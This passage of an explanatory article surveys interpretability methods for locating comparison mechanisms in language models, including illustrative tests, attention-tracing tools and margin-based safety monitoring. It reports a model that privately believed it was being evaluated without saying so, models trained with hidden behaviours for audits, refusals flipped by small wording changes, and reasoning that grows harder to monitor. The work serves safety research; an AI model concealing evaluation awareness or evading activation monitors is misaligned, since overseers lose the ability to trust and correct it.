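1. Find two inputs that differ only slightly but lead to different decisions, such as the aluminum prompt with atomic number 13 and with 50.
2. Trace the model's computation on both inputs and list the influential features that differ.
3. Vary the input in small steps and record how strongly each feature responds. Features that change smoothly suggest a quantity, and the steps they follow suggest what it is.
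4. Propose two quantities and find where the model brings them together.
5. Change each quantity inside the model and see whether the decision changes as a comparison would predict.

The first step works best with a decision that the model makes reliably. Gurnee and colleagues recommend behaviors that are common in training text, because the model is more likely to have a clear mechanism for them. They mention an earlier method that could help find such behaviors by grouping predictions with similar gradients, meaning that training on them would change the model's weights in similar ways. In a model with only 70 million parameters, line breaking in fixed-width text was one of the 400 largest groups.

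The fourth step has two main places to look, and one is a head's attention score. If the decision depends on where a head attends, researchers can split its score into pairs of features and check whether one quantity comes from the query and the other from the key. A high twist score alone doesn't show that the head compares the two quantities, because a head can rearrange a curve without preserving its order.

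If both quantities are present at the same token, the comparison is more likely to be in an MLP. Hindupur and colleagues located it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by patching the plane that holds both numbers while freezing the output of one later MLP at a time. When freezing an MLP greatly weakened the patch's effect, they searched that MLP for the neurons responsible. This is much faster than testing tens of thousands of neurons one by one.

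### Four tests

Suppose a model approves a purchase when the budget is at least as large as the price. Researchers suspect that it compares the two, but it might instead use a fixed threshold, such as approving whenever the budget is at least 60. It might also use a bag of heuristics, such as adding 2 points if the budget is at least 60, subtracting 2 if the price is at least 75, and approving if the total is positive.

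All three mechanisms decline a price of 60 when the budget is 50 and approve it when the budget is 65. Four tests can distinguish them: raise the budget, raise the price, raise both equally, and remove the proposed comparison step. One way to remove the step is to freeze it at the value it had before the change, so that it can't respond to the new price or budget.

The numbers in the table are made up for illustration. In the last two rows, the frozen step is the comparison in the first model, the budget threshold in the second, and the budget cue in the third.

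| Test | Price and budget | Comparison | Fixed threshold | Bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget by 20 | 60, 50 → 60, 70 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Raise the price by 20 | 60, 65 → 80, 65 | Decline | Approve | Decline |
| Raise both by 20 | 60, 50 → 80, 70 | Decline | Approve | Decline |
| Raise both by 20 | 60, 65 → 80, 85 | Approve | Approve | Decline |
| Freeze the step, raise the budget | 60, 50 → 60, 70 | Decline | Decline | Decline |
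| Freeze the step, raise the price | 60, 65 → 80, 65 | Approve | Approve | Decline |

Raising the price reveals the fixed threshold, because the model still approves. The heuristics are harder to detect because they give the right answer when either quantity rises alone, and they pass the equal-shift test from one starting point but not from the other. Researchers therefore need to repeat the tests from many starting points, including ones where the two quantities are close.

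Freezing a true comparison step blocks the effects of both the price and the budget, because both have to pass through it. If the model uses a bag of heuristics instead, the price cue can still change the answer when the budget cue is frozen.

This test also helps distinguish an earlier comparison from a competition between logits. Suppose every 10 units of budget add 1 to the logit for approving, and every 10 units of price add 1 to the logit for declining. This model would pass the first three tests from every starting point. But if researchers froze the component that carries the budget, raising the price could still change the answer, and they would find no step before the logits where freezing blocks the effects of both budget and price.

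It is best to run these tests on activations as well as prompts, because a higher price in the prompt may also change what kind of purchase the model represents. Changing only the encoded price avoids this, but the new activation should resemble one the model would normally produce. For example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped in mean vectors when they studied line breaking.

### Tools for tracing attention

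Many mechanisms in this field depend on attention heads, which are hard to interpret from a single task. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to show how a head behaves across many kinds of text. Users can sort heads by various measures, browse the passages where a head attends most strongly, and split any attention score into pairs of features.

The researchers used it to examine a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku compute the line width. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Removing this head to test line breaking would therefore disrupt other behaviors too.

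The year behavior also shows why it helps to vary the input in small steps. Both the attention patterns and the feature pairs suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But testing every year in the same prompt showed that the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

HeadVis also helped researchers find information stored at an unexpected token. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head, which responds to mismatched places, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, it varied a lot, with a median of 0.27, so a mismatch doesn't fully explain this head's attention. But the example shows that one of the quantities in a comparison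 may be stored at a token whose text is unrelated to it.

HeadVis examines one pair of tokens at a time, which is a weakness because the softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of all the others. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B, and looking at either token alone would not reveal the rule.

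The ACC++ method, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), takes this competition into account. It starts with a head that attends from one token to another. The method splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and splits the head's query-key matrix into separate directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal. It removes the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the head's attention between the two tokens falls below a chosen level. It then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals.

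ACC++ needs only one run of the model on each prompt and no second prompt for patching. On greater-than prompts, it produced much smaller circuits than the method it builds on:

| Model | Components, before → after | Connections, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 176 → 45 | 594 → 81 |
| Pythia-160M | 78 → 43 | 177 → 88 |

A smaller circuit is easier to inspect, but ACC++ explains only why attention heads attend where they do. GPT-2 small makes its greater-than comparison mostly in its MLPs, so ACC++ can trace how the start year reaches the MLPs but not how the MLPs use it.

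Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal, using prompts in which the model being studied must work out which of two people receives something. The descriptions fit the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. Even a vague description can pass this test. The circuits for this task also differed between prompts. In GPT-2 small they depended heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on small changes in wording. A comparison found on one prompt may therefore work differently on another.

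### Tools for proposing quantities

Other recent tools are designed to describe the contents of activations in words, which could help when researchers don't know which quantities to test. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into related words. Anthropic found that it identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

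In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases using other methods.

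This could help explain a puzzling decision. For example, if a model behaves well in one test and badly in another, it may be worth varying its belief that someone is evaluating it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description is only a hypothesis. No one has yet shown that either tool can recover a margin. Words such as "expensive" and "budget" might suggest what a model compares, but not how close the two quantities are.

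### What a margin could reveal

Reading a margin is useful for safety mainly because it could reveal near misses. With a price of 60, a budget of 59 gives a margin of −1 and a budget of 20 gives −40. If the model passes the margin through a sharp step, it will decline both purchases with the same confidence, and only the margin would show that it nearly approved the first. A similar measurement might identify harmful requests that a model refused but would have answered if the wording had been slightly different.

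The benefit of looking inside the model depends on where the comparison happens. If the decision depends only on which logit is largest, the output probabilities already show how close it was. If the model makes the comparison earlier, the margin may exist only as the input to certain neurons, so a monitor would have to read it there.

A bigger problem is that harm and confidence have no agreed scale. In line breaking, a margin of 2 means the word is two characters too long. A harm score that exceeds a helpfulness score by 2 has no such interpretation. It is also unclear what raising both scores by the same amount would mean, so the equal-shift test doesn't apply directly.

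Researchers could instead measure how much of one quantity offsets the other. Suppose moving an activation one unit along a harm direction turns an answer into a refusal, and moving it two units along a direction for legitimate purposes restores the answer. If the ratio stays near two from many starting points, the model is probably weighing the two quantities against each other. If the model applied a fixed threshold to harm, no amount of legitimate purpose would restore the answer, and if it used a bag of heuristics, the ratio would change abruptly. A competition between logits could also produce a steady ratio, so the freezing test would still be necessary.

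Even a well-measured margin can be misleading if the model compares the wrong quantities. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper that Karpathy didn't write, a monitor might have reported a large margin for a false answer.

### Why the tests can fail

Removing a real comparison step may have little effect if other components compensate. Kamath and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating the name in "Aunt Sally". They had to change the inputs to roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but needed fewer than half as many changes when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

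If removing a step doesn't change the decision, researchers should repeat the test with other components frozen, which can show that the step contributes. When a model can make a decision through more than one pathway, a monitor that watches only one of them could miss it.

The opposite error is also possible, because intervening on a learned direction can change decisions through a pathway that is normally dormant. A direction that controls refusals under intervention may therefore predict refusals poorly in ordinary use. Researchers who want to use the margin as a safety monitor should also check that it predicts decisions on new prompts without intervention.

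### Evidence from audits

Interpretability has already helped explain some safety-relevant behavior. When stated harmful intent lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice accuracy to 48.1%, Anthropic restored it to 93% by suppressing a single refusal feature. The researchers found this feature by tracing attention, without measuring a margin. They also knew the right answer to every question, an advantage most audits lack.

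Results are more mixed when the behavior is unknown. *AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviors, and an AI agent that tries to discover those behaviors using different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's outputs. The most effective of these used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that did well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

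Natural language autoencoders did better on another automated benchmark, where agents with them outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But results from models with implanted behaviors are hard to generalize. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the behavior into the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

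The success of prompt generation matters here because the search for a comparison begins with two similar inputs that lead to different decisions. Tools that need only the model's outputs could find such pairs with little effort, and researchers could then use interpretability methods to work out why the decisions differ.

### What laboratories now prioritize

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which favors work on specific safety problems where progress can be measured. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

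Part of the reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for monitoring activations, though a monitor may not need to read a margin. For example, a probe that detects deception could be useful without revealing which quantities the model compared.

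The search procedure seems better suited to another of Anthropic's priorities, finding the causes of unwanted behavior. After an incident, investigators have a specific decision and the text that led to it. They can change one part of the context at a time, find what reverses the decision, and trace the features involved. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on which contextual factors drove a model's decisions. Identifying these factors may require only the first few steps of the procedure, without a full account of the geometry.

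Continuous monitoring would be harder to justify, because the margin would have to mean the same thing across many kinds of requests and predict failures better than a simple probe trained on the decision itself. Researchers could test this on a decision that is easily reversed, such as a refusal that a small change in wording turns into compliance. They would check whether the margin was already small before the change.
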